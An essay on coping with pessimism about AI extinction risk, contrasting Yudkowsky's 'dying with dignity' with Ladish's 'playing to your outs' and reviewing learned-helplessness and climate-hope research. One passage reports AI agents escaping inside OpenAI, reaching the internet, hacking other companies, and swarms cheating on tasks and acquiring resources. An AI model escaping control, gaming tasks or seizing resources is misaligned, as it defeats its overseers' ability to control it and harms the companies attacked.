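The measure works better as a motivational aid. *MIRI's “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* defends this use, arguing that a slightly wrong goal distorts a person's decisions less than a false belief does. An engineer can use log-odds to see that doubling a tiny chance is a real achievement. When she is choosing between a safe plan and a gamble, she should compare their total chances of success instead.

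### What caution means in practice

A cautious pessimist tells the truth, but this can also do harm. One reader's brother had decided not to worry about AI because Yudkowsky struck him as an alarmist. Yudkowsky knew that his post might also drive some readers to desperation, so publishing it was itself a gamble, though an honest one. He wrote that he had tried for a while not to panic people and that it hadn't particularly worked. He thought any world that survives will have needed people to discuss the danger openly.

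Honesty doesn't require people to say everything they think, as another commenter observed in an argument about whether the movement should hire public relations staff. A researcher who testifies about computer chips can leave out her P(doom) unless a legislator asks for it, in which case she should give her real figure and say how uncertain it is.

She also chooses work that will do some good, or at least no harm, if her assumptions are wrong. In 2021 Yudkowsky wanted a team of trustworthy people who could run large machine-learning experiments without publishing them, because he thought almost any lucky breakthrough would require one. A colleague of his at MIRI later suggested building such teams in advance, listing the surprises that might make alignment easier and deciding what evidence would reveal each one, and recruiting physicists, who might see the problem differently.

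Political work can be similar. One reader gave the example of electing a president who understands the danger. This wouldn't solve alignment, but such a president would be more likely to act on an urgent warning from scientists, as Franklin Roosevelt did after Einstein wrote to him about the atomic bomb. None of these projects is completely safe, since a skilled team might leave to build dangerous systems and a worried president might start a race. But the people involved can notice such problems and change course, which is much harder after a fraud or an attack.

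Caution also means not acting alone on a strange idea. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* quotes Connor Leahy, an entrepreneur who campaigns on AI risk, advising people not to do anything "stupid and rash." Leahy thought an action that is far outside normal behavior and looks bad to many people probably is bad. This test is crude, since founding an institute to study superintelligence must have looked strange to many people too. It works better as a reason to ask for other opinions.

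Someone who expects the world to end may need stricter rules than her neighbors. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that people who put themselves under unusual stress may have to hold themselves to a higher standard than society demands. She could decide while she is calm that she won't lie to officials, threaten anyone or break into a computer system, and tell a few friends, so that she doesn't have to decide when she is frightened. She would occasionally keep a rule when breaking it would have been better, and she can't know beforehand how much harm that would do.

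Law and ordinary politics suit this approach because other people can examine a proposal before it takes effect. Someone with a P(doom) of 99% and someone with a P(doom) of 10% can support the same inspection scheme, and if it works badly, a legislature can amend it. Yudkowsky came to put most of his remaining hope in an international treaty. But politics is slow, and a treaty that takes ten years will not help if a company builds superintelligence in two. A person who expects this will find caution hardest to accept, but she would still need a faster plan that works.

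## The case for continuing to aim at success

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish took it as given that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should raise the log-odds of survival as far as they can. He called his strategy identical to Yudkowsky's, but unlike Yudkowsky, he wanted people to keep winning in mind as the goal while they worked.

Ladish thought part of the problem was the phrase "dying with dignity." When he searched the web for it, the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their own lives. Yudkowsky had defined the term to include fighting on, but it still made Ladish picture a patient who is peaceful and has stopped trying to survive. Ladish thought hope was a useful motivator and that a person could keep it while fully acknowledging grim probabilities.

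### Finding an out before playing to it

His alternative came out of a conversation about Magic: The Gathering, a card game in which players try to reduce each other's life points to zero. Limiting the damage almost always fails for a player who is far enough behind, though it is tempting when she is losing. She can instead play to her outs, which means planning for an unlikely event that would let her win, such as drawing a certain card or her opponent failing to draw one.

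Suppose a card player expects to survive one more attack but not two, whatever she does. Her opponent has 5 life points, and four of the 40 cards left in her deck deal 3 damage each. If she defends this turn, she stays healthier, but no single card she could draw next turn would win. If she attacks now, she cuts her opponent to 3 points and has a 10% chance of drawing a card that wins the game. She should attack, and she can do so knowing that she will probably lose.

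Ladish didn't think people could apply this directly to AI, because the world is far more complicated than a card game and nobody can simply wait for a particular card. He told them to find a real out first, which might take most of their time. They could look for alignment methods that might work, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would slow the race between companies. He said he didn't know of any outs himself, so he was working on things he thought an out might require and hoping somebody would come up with a good one.

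One of his readers wanted to offer the world's best mathematicians and engineers the salaries of top athletes to spend about a year on alignment. Another listed a protest movement that delays research by ten years, and an accident in which a moderately powerful AI does a lot of damage, makes headlines and gives governments a last chance to rein in the industry. These possibilities call for very different behavior. A donor can offer the salaries right away, but nobody can ethically cause the accident, so the most anyone can do is have a good bill ready in case it happens.

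### A refusal to aim for dignity

The most prominent reply to Yudkowsky's own post was much angrier. A user called AI_WAIFU dismissed the idea with an obscenity and wrote that, whatever the odds, trying to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up." AI_WAIFU expected to have more energy to work for a prize than for a dignified death. The prize named was a joke, "a catgirl volcano lair," but the point about motivation was serious. AI_WAIFU also imagined looking back from a future in which humanity had survived, didn't want to remember having made dignity the goal, and so planned to think carefully about the next move and get to work.

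AI_WAIFU's reply doesn't dispute Yudkowsky's P(doom). One reader thought Yudkowsky deserved more attention than an unknown user because he had spent many hours over 15 years trying to help other people work on the problem. That experience is a reason to take his forecast seriously, but it is weaker evidence about what motivates a stranger. Another reader thought AI_WAIFU was expressing a value, which the difficulty of alignment can't refute. This is true of the wish to keep fighting, but whether dignity motivates people poorly is a factual question, and the answer could differ between AI_WAIFU and other people.

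Someone else suggested that Yudkowsky could have replaced "dignity" with "heroism" throughout without losing accuracy. The word would probably have cheered up some readers. It might also have appealed to people who want a starring role at the end of the world, an attitude Yudkowsky has tried to avoid in himself.

### Soares on mood and odds

Ladish said he had "detached" his "grimometer" because it wasn't helping him. He was following advice from Nate Soares, who had noticed that many people seem to have an internal gauge of how grim the world is and feel obliged to keep it accurate. When they hear about an earthquake, they become a little grimmer, and they may feel guilty if the feeling fades too soon. Soares compared them to a film detective whose jaw tightens as the danger to a kidnapped child grows, and who can't relax until the child is rescued.

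Soares thought it was terrible to use mood to track the state of the world, because mood has perhaps seven to twelve settings, while the world contains billions of people and an enormous possible future. Someone who matched their mood to all of that would feel as grim as possible until humanity was safe. If they adjusted the scale so that ordinary life covered its whole range, their mood would swing with distant economic news. Soares thought grimness was useful for buckling down when a task got harder, but that people should let it go when they had a chance to rest, since someone can be determined to fix terrible things and still enjoy a picnic.

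If an AI risk worker's estimate of humanity's chance of survival falls from 10% to 5%, she may need to change what she does, but she can work out how without feeling worse. For example, if the estimate fell because she now expects superintelligence in three years, she should probably drop a ten-year project.

Soares follows his own advice to some extent. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) hadn't become optimists, but they marked the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by giving away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting."

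One of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI compared Soares's advice with the opposite advice, which is to try to feel the emotions that match reality. He thought each was good for some people but could do harm if taken too far. People who detach their mood completely may stop taking in bad news, and people who try to feel its full weight may be unable to work.

### Objections to playing to outs

Joe Collman warned that nobody can list all the outs for AI. One commenter built on this warning by showing how an incomplete list can reverse the advice. Sometimes one of the outs is that the next few turns won't be as bad as the player fears, and in that case ordinary sensible play usually beats a gamble.

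In the example above, suppose there is a 25% chance that her opponent's hand is much weaker than she thinks. If she has defended, she wins half of those games, for a 12.5% chance overall. If she has attacked, she is so exposed that she loses even to a weak hand unless she draws the right card, so her chance is still 10%. Defending was therefore the better play, although attacking was best for the outs she had thought of. In AI, the equivalent of the weak hand might be that alignment turns out easier than expected, or that politicians become alarmed in time. The commenter concluded that people should learn more about the state of the game, and that if this was all Ladish's advice meant, he should drop the card-game language.

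Ladish agreed that finding outs is very hard but thought increasing dignity was no easier. He wrote that people will probably lose if they don't have a map to victory, and he expected that in most worlds where humanity survives, somebody found an out and played to it.

A defender of dignity disagreed that judging a plan's dignity was as hard as judging its chance of success. He thought people could tell which of two plans was more dignified even when both seemed to leave the chance of survival at 0% because the difference in their odds was too small to notice. He used "dignified" to mean sane and made by people who cared whether they survived, and he warned against confusing this with not making a fuss or not looking strange. His argument is probably the best one for Yudkowsky's approach when nobody can see a way to win, but no one has checked whether people's sense of dignity corresponds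 to anything that improves the odds.

In practice, the two sides favor similar work, and an engineer could do the same job under either approach. Ladish was working on things that any route to success might require, and the defender of dignity wanted general-purpose work that would be useful whatever happened.

The second objection was that "playing to your outs" invites people to assume whatever would make their plans work. Ladish acknowledged the risk and proposed separating comfortable assumptions from things that have to happen in any world where people survive. If no real out turned up, he wanted people to keep searching instead of settling for the closest thing to one. The rule is sound, but a frightened person with a favorite plan may have trouble telling which kind of assumption she is making. One commenter said the new phrase would work best for people who had already absorbed Yudkowsky's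 warnings against self-deception. If so, Ladish's essay is good to read after the April post but risky to read in place of it.

He had no real answer to the complaint that a hundred people playing to different outs would get in each other's way. He thought a shortage of good plans was the bigger problem, but good plans can also conflict. If one group wants to work closely with an AI company and another wants to turn the public against it, they would need to talk to each other before acting.

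Ladish also did not fully answer the objection that even the most promising plan may have downsides that its small chance of success doesn't justify. The critic thought Ladish could easily be right that most crazy plans are unlikely to work and still miss the point. When every plan has a tiny chance, the most promising one may be crazy, and someone who thinks only about winning will carry it out anyway.

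Ladish's language has one technical advantage, which a commenter pointed out. A player who wants to win maximizes her total chance of winning, so she avoids the mistakes that come from maximizing average log-odds. Ladish himself, however, had said that he was trying to maximize log-odds.

### "Have we already lost?"

Four years later, in April 2026, someone in the field published the first part of *Have we already lost?*, which defines losing as passing a point after which catastrophe is both likely and effectively outside the AI safety community's control. This is nearly the same as hopelessness, but applied to a whole community. One reader rightly objected that people outside the community might still be able to steer events, so the community could become powerless without humanity being doomed.

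The author wrote the series very quickly for Inkhaven, a blogging residency. According to Slime Mold Time Mold's *links for april 2026* (2026), about 55 residents had to publish at least 500 words every day that month. The posts are therefore one insider's candid impressions rather than a careful study.

The author first described the plan as of 2024. The community would buy time, mainly by getting AI companies to promise to stop if tests showed dangerous abilities. It would then develop AI that could double or triple researchers' productivity but was still weak enough to control with improvised methods. Finally, it would use that AI to solve the remaining technical and political problems before anyone built a superintelligence. The last step had received the least thought, and many people hoped to "wing it." A reader remarked that this had been one circle's plan, and that others had been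 working to keep different plans alive.

The second part of *Have we already lost?* recounts the news since then, most of it bad. The author, who had helped write the original proposal for the companies' promises, now thought those promises were unlikely to hold. Several companies had made weaker promises than Anthropic's, Elon Musk's company xAI had plausibly broken its own, and Anthropic had loosened the policy it pioneered. AI was advancing so fast that nearly full automation of coding by 2028 seemed possible. The most ambitious technical research, including attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, had not produced major successes. The US administration openly opposed AI safety and had antagonized the allies that any international agreement would need.

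The author also estimated that Anthropic now employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, and that AI safety no longer really existed outside the company. One commenter called this an exaggeration and pointed to the many other organizations in the field. Another thought the claim was plausible for technical work but false for policy and public opinion.

The third part of *Have we already lost?* still concludes that the answer is no, mainly because almost nobody building or regulating AI wants to die and the American public is very skeptical of the technology. The author acknowledged that voters were worried about jobs and electricity, not extinction, but expected them to support future restrictions anyway. Most of the government institutes and company safety teams that existed in 2024 still existed. Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI despite having less computing power, which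 made it more plausible that a company concerned about safety could lead the field. Improvised methods of control had also kept working on more capable models than some people had expected.

A more surprising reason was the quarrel between the United States and Europe over Greenland. The author thought it had made European governments more willing to take drastic action against an American push for superintelligence, if their leaders came to believe in the danger. One commenter replied that Europe had sent only about 200 troops. Another asked what European leaders could do, then mentioned that Taiwan's chipmakers depend on equipment from the Netherlands. A Dutch refusal to supply that equipment comes close to an out in Ladish's sense, because it is unlikely but would slow the growth of computing power, and people could prepare the case for it now.

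Some of these reasons are weaker than they look. The hope that Anthropic will stay ahead and the worry that it employs too much of the field both concern reliance on one company. If that company's leaders are wrong about something important, its success makes matters worse.

Another reason for hope looked wrong within weeks. The author had written that AI systems did not coherently pursue goals of their own and had not tried to sabotage the companies' work. But Yudkowsky and colleagues describe AI agents that began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. They say swarms of agents coordinated to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. These incidents may also provide a new reason for hope, because they resemble the alarming accident that Ladish's reader had listed as an out in 2022.

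The author gave reasons to think success is still possible but left the new plan for a later post. In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, offered a plan of its own. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list and a road map, setting out the best course the group could think of and what would happen if people followed it. The plan is a literal attempt to aim at success, and it gives critics specific steps to attack.

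Others have looked for ways to succeed that don't require people to behave so well. *Success without dignity* argues that danger is likely by default but not certain. Much depends on how accurately companies reward good behavior when training AI, and they have commercial reasons to do this accurately even if they never think about extinction.

Seru (2026), in *Against Desperation*, went further and questioned what counts as winning. She doubted that anyone would meaningfully slow AI down and expected AI that outperforms top human experts to arrive within about three years, probably without the alignment its makers wanted. Many people think humanity would then have lost, but Seru thought people might still live well alongside such minds, and that years of hostile treatment in the name of safety had made this harder. If she is right, humanity could still do well in some futures that most pessimists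 count as losses. But this is the kind of comforting possibility that Yudkowsky told people not to rely on, so her proposal needs an argument for why a powerful AI with its own goals would leave people room to flourish.

### Caring about the goal or the contribution

Ladish and Yudkowsky recommend much the same work but differ mainly on what a person should attach her feelings to. Yudkowsky advised readers not to focus their emotions on a goal they will probably never reach, and to take satisfaction in how much they improve the odds of reaching it. Ladish, by contrast, found that thinking about a glorious future for humanity helped him get up in the morning.

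Someone who cares only about her contribution can feel good about her work while the world gets worse, but she may grow content with contributions too small to matter. Someone who cares about the goal has a reason to ask whether her project could ever help achieve it, but bad news may discourage her more. Soares's advice reduces that risk, because she can want the goal badly without letting her mood depend on the odds of success.

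One commenter defended dignity by arguing that people should come to terms with death early, while AGI was still easy to ignore. If survival depends on somebody seizing a lucky chance in the last months before superintelligence, he thought, the people involved shouldn't be panicking for the first time then. He saw it as a bad sign if they were already turning to something more cheerful.

Another commenter had gone through something like mourning, mostly in October 2017, and thought it had been important. But he didn't think mourning was "the right air to be breathing hour-to-hour" while he got his work done. On this view, a person might need Yudkowsky's post for a period of mourning and Ladish's for most of the working days that follow.

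Ladish was very confident that the phrase "dying with dignity" was bad for him and somewhat confident that his own phrase, about outs, would help people like him, but not very confident that the change would be good in general. Yudkowsky's colleague likewise advised people to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked, since people know themselves best.

It is hard to define what it means for this attitude to work. One skeptic suspected that readers liked Ladish's essay mainly because it was less depressing than the April post, not because it directed them to anything useful. A person who adopts the attitude could write down her estimate of survival and what she is working on, then review both in three months. If the estimate has risen without any good news, hope has probably biased it. If she feels better but is doing the same work as before, or easier work, the attitude has done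 little beyond improving her mood.

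## Does hopelessness reduce effort and problem solving?

Most of the arguments about facing bad odds rely on the assumption that people who think they can't win will stop trying or think less clearly. Psychologists began testing a version of this assumption in the 1960s, using dogs. They use the term learned helplessness for what happens when animals or people go through bad events they can't control and then become passive or perform worse, even in a new situation where they could help themselves.

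### Shocks, noise and anagrams

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, compared three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group got 64 electric shocks while strapped into a harness, and could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. The second group got shocks of the same strength and average length, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group got no shocks in the harness. The researchers then put each dog in a two-compartment box, where it could escape a shock by jumping over a shoulder-high barrier.

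| Experience in the harness | Average failures to escape in 10 trials | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could stop | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Shocks the dog couldn't stop | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The first two groups had received almost the same shocks, so the shocks alone can't explain the difference. A week later, five of the six worst dogs still failed every trial. Some of the passive dogs occasionally jumped and escaped, but they didn't seem to learn from it and went back to accepting the shock.

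The groups were small, and the researchers excluded two dogs that never learned to press the panel, which could have made the first group look better than it was. They later tested one of the two in the box, and it escaped normally.

In a second experiment, they let nine dogs practice escaping in the box before giving them uncontrollable shocks in the harness. These dogs later escaped about as well as dogs that had received no harness shocks. They also pressed the useless panel more often than dogs without the practice. Experience of control seemed to protect them, an effect the researchers later called immunization.

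In *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, Hiroto (1974) ran a similar experiment on 96 students, using a loud tone. A third of them could stop the tone by pressing a button, a third had a button that did nothing, and a third skipped this stage. Everyone then got a sliding knob that stopped the tone when moved to the correct side, which alternated from trial to trial. The students whose button hadn't worked failed on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13% and 11% for the other two groups.

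The comparison was less well controlled than the one with dogs, because students with a working button had heard the tone for an average of 1.4 seconds at a time, while those without one had heard it for the full five seconds. However, both groups rated it about equally unpleasant.

Hiroto also told half of the students that stopping the noise depended on their skill, and the other half that it was a guessing game controlled by the experimenter. Those told it was a guessing game prevented the noise on only 3.2 trials, compared with 6.1 for the others. This may be the most relevant result for people who work on AI risk, because Hiroto changed what the students believed about their control only by what he told them. But although the students who thought they were guessing took longer to start preventing the noise, they were not significantly more likely to sit through all of it.

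Hiroto then worked with Seligman to test whether helplessness carries over from one kind of task to another. In *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man* (1975), they exposed some students to uncontrollable noise and gave others puzzles that involved working out which feature of a pattern, such as a square border, the experimenter had in mind. In the unsolvable version, the experimenter had nothing in mind and said "correct" or "incorrect" on a fixed schedule. This time, the noise lasted equally long for students with and without control.

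Afterwards, the students tried either to stop a noise or to solve 20 anagrams. All the anagrams had their letters scrambled in the same order (for example, "triad" became IARDT), so a student who noticed the pattern could solve the rest in seconds.

| First experience | Later task | Result compared with other students |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollable noise | Stopping a noise | Worse |
| Three unsolvable puzzles | Stopping a noise | Worse |
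| Uncontrollable noise | Anagrams | More failures and slower answers, but no significant delay in finding the pattern |
| Three unsolvable puzzles | Anagrams | No significant difference |
| Four unsolvable puzzles | Anagrams | Worse |

The experiment in the fourth row most resembles research, since the students failed at one intellectual problem and then faced another. It shows no clear effect. Hiroto and Seligman repeated it with 24 new students and added a fourth puzzle, and this time they found an effect. Perhaps three failures were too few. But each group had only eight students, and the researchers repeated only the experiment that had disappointed them, so luck could also explain the difference.

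The students who had no control also reported trying as hard as everyone else on both tasks. If their reports were accurate, helplessness hurt their thinking rather than their effort. Other psychologists suggested that people who fail at such puzzles keep testing wrong hypotheses rather than becoming passive. Somebody who has ruled out every simple answer to an unsolvable puzzle may start looking for complicated ones, and keep doing so when the next problem is easy. A safety researcher in this state might work long hours on increasingly strange ideas.

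The effect is also unreliable. One later experiment tested ways to cure helplessness in students who had heard an inescapable noise, but it failed to reproduce the earlier helplessness effects. Hiroto and Seligman didn't know whether the effect persisted outside the laboratory, because the students could tell that both tasks belonged to the same study.

### How the theory changed

Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that uncontrollable events seem to affect motivation, thinking and emotion. They theorized that animals and people who experience such events learn that nothing they do makes a difference, and expect this to stay true. They therefore have less reason to try, and if they do try and succeed, they are slower to realize that their action worked.

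Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm argued in 1975 that failure often makes people try harder before it makes them helpless. They drew on Brehm's theory of reactance, which says that people who lose a freedom they expected to have get angry and try to win it back. They predicted that someone who expects to control an outcome will respond to the first few failures with more effort, and will become helpless only once failure has convinced her that she has no control. They also predicted that the more the outcome matters to her, the harder she will try at first and the more completely she will give up later, and that someone who never expected control will give up without first trying harder. The same year, Susan Roth and Larry Kubal reported that a little exposure to unsolvable problems improved students' later performance, while more exposure made it worse.

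This theory would explain why Yudkowsky's April 2022 post on dying with dignity led some readers to start working on alignment and discouraged others. A confident newcomer may take terrible odds as a challenge, while someone who has already failed for ten years may take them as confirmation that more effort won't help. This is plausible, but nobody measured those readers' expectations before they read the post.

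The original theory also didn't account for how differently people react to the same failure. In 1978 Lyn Abramson, Seligman and John Teasdale proposed that people's reactions depend on how they explain the failure. They predicted that people who blame a lasting cause would stay helpless for longer, and that people who blame a broad cause would be helpless in more areas of life. People who blame themselves would also lose self-esteem.

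Abramson and her colleagues compared a father whose child is dying of leukemia with a student who keeps failing mathematics. The father believes nobody could save the child, while the student believes other people could pass but he can't. Both may give up, but only the student is likely to conclude that something is wrong with him.

Most pessimists about AI sound more like the father. They think alignment is too hard for humanity in the time available, not that they are unusually bad at it. The 1978 theory suggests that such people could become passive while still thinking well of themselves. A younger researcher who thinks somebody cleverer would have solved the problem by now is more like the student.

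An experiment in *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976) suggests that blaming failure on the difficulty of the problem may protect people's later performance. Students first tried puzzles, some of them unsolvable, and then anagrams. Depressed students did much better on the anagrams if they blamed their earlier failure on the difficulty of the puzzles rather than on their own incompetence. The researchers concluded that failure makes people helpless only when it lowers their belief in their own ability. If so, a researcher who is certain that no one can solve alignment might still think clearly about other problems.

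In 1989 Abramson, Gerald Metalsky and Lauren Alloy revised the theory to be about hopelessness. They defined hopelessness almost as it is defined here, but also included the expectation that something one badly wants won't happen. They proposed that hopelessness is enough to cause one type of depression, whose symptoms include sadness, low energy and slowness to start things, though they thought depression could also have other causes.

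The 1989 theory also distinguishes hopelessness about most of one's life from pessimism about a single area, which should usually do less damage unless it concerns an outcome that matters enormously. Human extinction is an unusual case because it is a single event that would end everything else a person cares about. Hopelessness about AI might therefore spread to a person's marriage, savings and hobbies, or she might keep it separate from them, as Yudkowsky seems to do.

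Alloy, Abramson and their colleagues later followed students at two American universities for several years and found that those who habitually explained bad events in the most pessimistic ways were more likely to become depressed. This supports the theory, but the habit they studied concerns ordinary setbacks. Someone who explains a failed exam optimistically can still be persuaded by a pessimistic argument about superintelligence.

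Maier and Seligman changed their minds about the basic mechanism in 2016, almost fifty years after the dog experiments. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, explain why. The old theory had never accounted for how briefly the effect usually lasted. Animals were typically passive for only two or three days after uncontrollable shocks, which is odd if they had learned that their actions were useless. (The dogs that still failed after a week had by then failed in the box as well as in the harness.)

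Maier's laboratory repeated the three-group design with rats, one group of which could stop shocks to the tail by turning a wheel. Uncontrollable shocks strongly activated cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem that releases the chemical serotonin. When researchers blocked this activity, the rats didn't become passive. Activating the cells with drugs, without any shocks, made rats behave as though they had received uncontrollable shocks.

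Shocks that a rat could stop produced much less of this activity. The brainstem region is too small, and receives too little information, to detect whether turning the wheel ends the shock. Part of the prefrontal cortex detects this instead and quiets the brainstem region. So Baratta and colleagues now think that passivity is the unlearned, default response to prolonged bad events, and that animals learn that they have control. Learning this also changes how the prefrontal cortex responds to later shocks, which would explain why early practice protected the dogs.

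Rats that could stop the shocks had the same rise in stress hormones as rats that couldn't, and lost as much of their liking for sugar water. So an animal can evidently be under great stress without becoming passive. This fits the distinction between despair and hopelessness, although a hormone level in a rat is a poor measure of despair.

The two theories suggest different remedies. Under the old theory, a discouraged researcher needs to unlearn the belief that nothing works. Under the new one, she needs to experience control over something, which might not have to be AI. Finishing a month-long project could help, even if it contributes little to alignment, provided she then returns to the harder work. Applying results from rats, nearly all of them male, to people's careers is a large extrapolation. If it holds, the easy problems that Yudkowsky and Wentworth dislike may have a use that neither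 of them considered.

### Giving up on unattainable goals

In research on helplessness, giving up is considered a malfunction because the dogs could have escaped. But continuing to pursue an unattainable goal wastes effort and can make a person miserable. In *Adaptive self-regulation of unattainable goals* (2003), Carsten Wrosch and colleagues studied how easily people let go of such goals and how easily they find new ones. They surveyed 115 students, then 120 younger and older adults, then 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. They found that both abilities can be associated with greater wellbeing.

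Later work suggests that the benefit of letting go of goals is small. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of 7,241 people, in which wellbeing correlated at 0.08 with letting go of goals and at 0.19 with taking up new ones. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) The 2025 review collected 235 studies and rates the evidence as low to moderate in quality, because results varied widely and most studies measured everything at one time.

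Such studies can't show whether adjusting goals makes people happier or happier people adjust more easily. Haase and colleagues (2021) followed people over time and found evidence that happier people adjust more easily, at least in taking up new goals. Results also depend on the type of question. Most researchers ask people how they usually respond when they have to give something up. In *Situational and Dispositional Goal Adjustment* (2013), researchers also asked about one particular blocked goal, and depressive symptoms later increased more in the people who had let go of it most. Letting go may have hurt them, or they may have let go because they were already becoming depressed.

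This research gives only limited support to someone who wants to ease off because the odds look hopeless. It measures how the person feels, but AI risk work is also meant to protect other people. If a researcher is happier after quitting, that doesn't show that quitting was the right decision.

A goal can also be attainable even when success is unlikely. If the chance of survival is 1% and a researcher's work might help, survival is still an attainable goal. Psychologists can usually let people decide for themselves which goals are unattainable, but people in AI safety disagree about which goals those are.

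Quitting might not end her attachment to the goal either, since she would still be in danger and may have children whose future she can't stop caring about. According to the 2025 review, theorists have long thought that wellbeing suffers when people stop working toward a goal but stay attached to it. They say the same about people who keep working toward a goal they no longer believe in, which may describe some of those who stay.

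People can replace a goal and still keep some of their reasons for pursuing it. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* lists three ways to do this, which are finding another route to the same end, adopting a different end, and settling for a smaller version of the original goal. A discouraged theorist who moves into policy is taking another route. Yudkowsky's advice to raise the log-odds of survival, rather than insist on survival, is close to a smaller version. The stronger correlation for new goals modestly supports such changes over simply quitting, although none of these studies tested a goal like dignity.

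### Hope and action on climate change

Climate change is probably the closest comparison that researchers have studied in depth. It is a slow global threat that no individual can stop, and many people think it is too late to stop it at all. Campaigners have argued for years about whether to offer the public hope. Some suspect that hope makes people complacent, and they call it "hopium."

*Hopium or empowering hope?* (2023) combines 46 studies of hope and engagement with climate change. Engagement included actions such as taking public transport or contacting officials, as well as intentions to act and support for climate policies. People who reported more hope were somewhat more engaged, with a correlation of 0.18, but the relationship depended heavily on what they were hopeful about.

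The table restates the main correlations as percentages. Each figure is the percentage of people in the top half on the first measure who would also be in the top half on the second, if both measures followed a bell curve. With no relationship, the figure would be 50%.

| Measures compared | Correlation | In the top half on both |
|---|---|---|
| Letting go of goals, and wellbeing | 0.08 | 53% |
| Taking up new goals, and wellbeing | 0.19 | 56% |
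| General hope about climate change, and engagement | 0.13 | 54% |
| Hope about taking action, and engagement | 0.40 | 63% |
| Hope that climate change isn't a real problem, and engagement | −0.40 | 37% |

People who are generally optimistic about the climate are only slightly more engaged. Engagement correlates much more strongly with hope that comes from thinking about actions one could take, alone or with others. This suggests that believing one's effort is futile matters more than believing the outlook is bad. But part of the stronger correlation may be circular, since someone who already wants to join a campaign is likely to feel hopeful when a researcher asks about joining one.

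Experiments are a better test of whether hope causes action. On average, giving people hopeful messages or experiences increased their engagement by 0.08 standard deviations. This means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had received the hopeful treatment would be more engaged about 52% of the time.

The most common messages told people that society could deal with climate change, and they had no significant effect. Messages about what the individual could achieve had an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, but there were only two of them and the result was marginally significant. Two longer programs, including a training course, had an effect of 0.49 standard deviations. Once the researchers excluded one outlier, the treatments that raised hope the most did not raise engagement more than the others. The successful treatments may therefore have worked for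 some other reason, such as teaching people what to do.

Psychologists disagree about how to interpret this research. *Hope and climate-change engagement from a psychological perspective* (2023) argues that hope as a belief is linked to engagement more consistently than hope as a feeling is, but the combined analysis found no significant difference between the two. *Does it help to hope (in the context of climate change)?*, an essay on the website Mindwise, argues that hope helps people cope with their emotions but doesn't make them act. The experiments mostly support the essay, at least for short messages.

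Doubt can also accompany willingness to act. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a national survey of Americans that distinguished constructive doubt, the belief that people probably won't do enough, from fatalistic doubt, the belief that they can't do anything. Among the 1,310 people in the analysis, constructive doubt was weakly associated with greater willingness to take political action (r = 0.14), while fatalistic doubt was more strongly associated with less willingness (r = −0.43).

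The fatalism questions measured more than hopelessness, so these results are weaker evidence for separating pessimism from hopelessness than they seem. One question was whether it was already too late, and a hopeless activist might say yes. Another was whether humans can't affect the climate because "you can't fight Mother Nature," and someone who doubts that humans are to blame might agree. Some people who scored high on fatalism may therefore have been unworried rather than hopeless. Hopeless AI risk workers are worried by definition, so the −0.43 probably overstates the effect hopelessness would have on them.

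The survey also recorded what people said they would do if someone they respected asked them to, not what they had done. Brittany Bloodhart, a social psychologist who worked on the survey, acknowledged this limitation to Undark.

In earlier interviews at a climate march, a common answer was that people had no hope but had come out of duty. Others had arrived without hope and found it when they saw the crowd. The interviews show that hopelessness doesn't always prevent action, though they can't show how many hopeless people stayed at home. They also suggest that part of the link between hope and engagement exists because taking part makes people hopeful. If that is common, waiting to feel hopeful before acting is a mistake.

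### How far this applies to AI risk workers

The dogs and students learned that they lacked control by failing dozens of times in a row. Most AI risk workers have had no comparable experience, because the catastrophe they fear has not happened and can happen only once. They became pessimistic through arguments and news. This makes them more like the students whom Hiroto told that they were playing a guessing game, who showed a milder effect than the students with broken buttons.

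MIRI's older staff are a partial exception. They worked for years on a technical approach to alignment that Yudkowsky considers a failure, so they have long experience with failure. But unlike the harnessed dogs in the learned helplessness experiments, they chose their problems, understood why particular ideas had failed, and could change direction.

People also usually lower their goals in response to clear feedback. Theobald and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 studies and found that people raise their goals after success and lower them after failure, with larger changes when the gap between goal and performance is larger (the correlation was 0.51). Much of this adjustment seems to depend on how capable people feel. Someone trying to prevent human extinction never gets clear feedback on her performance, so she might pursue an impossible goal for twenty years or give up on a possible one because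 of a bad week.

The feedback a researcher gets comes from her own projects, and it may have little to do with humanity's chances. In Wentworth's story of the AI safety field, Bob gets a steady supply of encouraging toy results. Based on research on helplessness, we would expect him to stay energetic even if his work is irrelevant and the world is getting more dangerous. Alice, who is honest about getting nowhere on a harder problem, would be more likely to become helpless, even if her P(doom) were lower than his. If this is right, how researchers' last few projects went is a better guide to who will lose heart than their P(doom).

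The human experiments measured performance minutes after a failure, and the passivity in animals usually lasted for days, so we can't learn from them what ten years of expecting the end of the world does to a person. We can learn little more about long-term effects from the climate research. All the purely correlational studies in *Hopium or empowering hope?* measured hope and engagement at a single moment, and only three of the 24 experiments checked for effects later on. Also, only one study sampled activists.

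Activists may respond to hopeful messages differently from the general public. Being told that society can solve the problem may do nothing for someone who hardly thinks about the climate but help someone who is close to quitting after years of campaigning. It may also help activists less than the public, since dedicated people may have reasons to continue that don't depend on hope, like the marchers who came out of duty.

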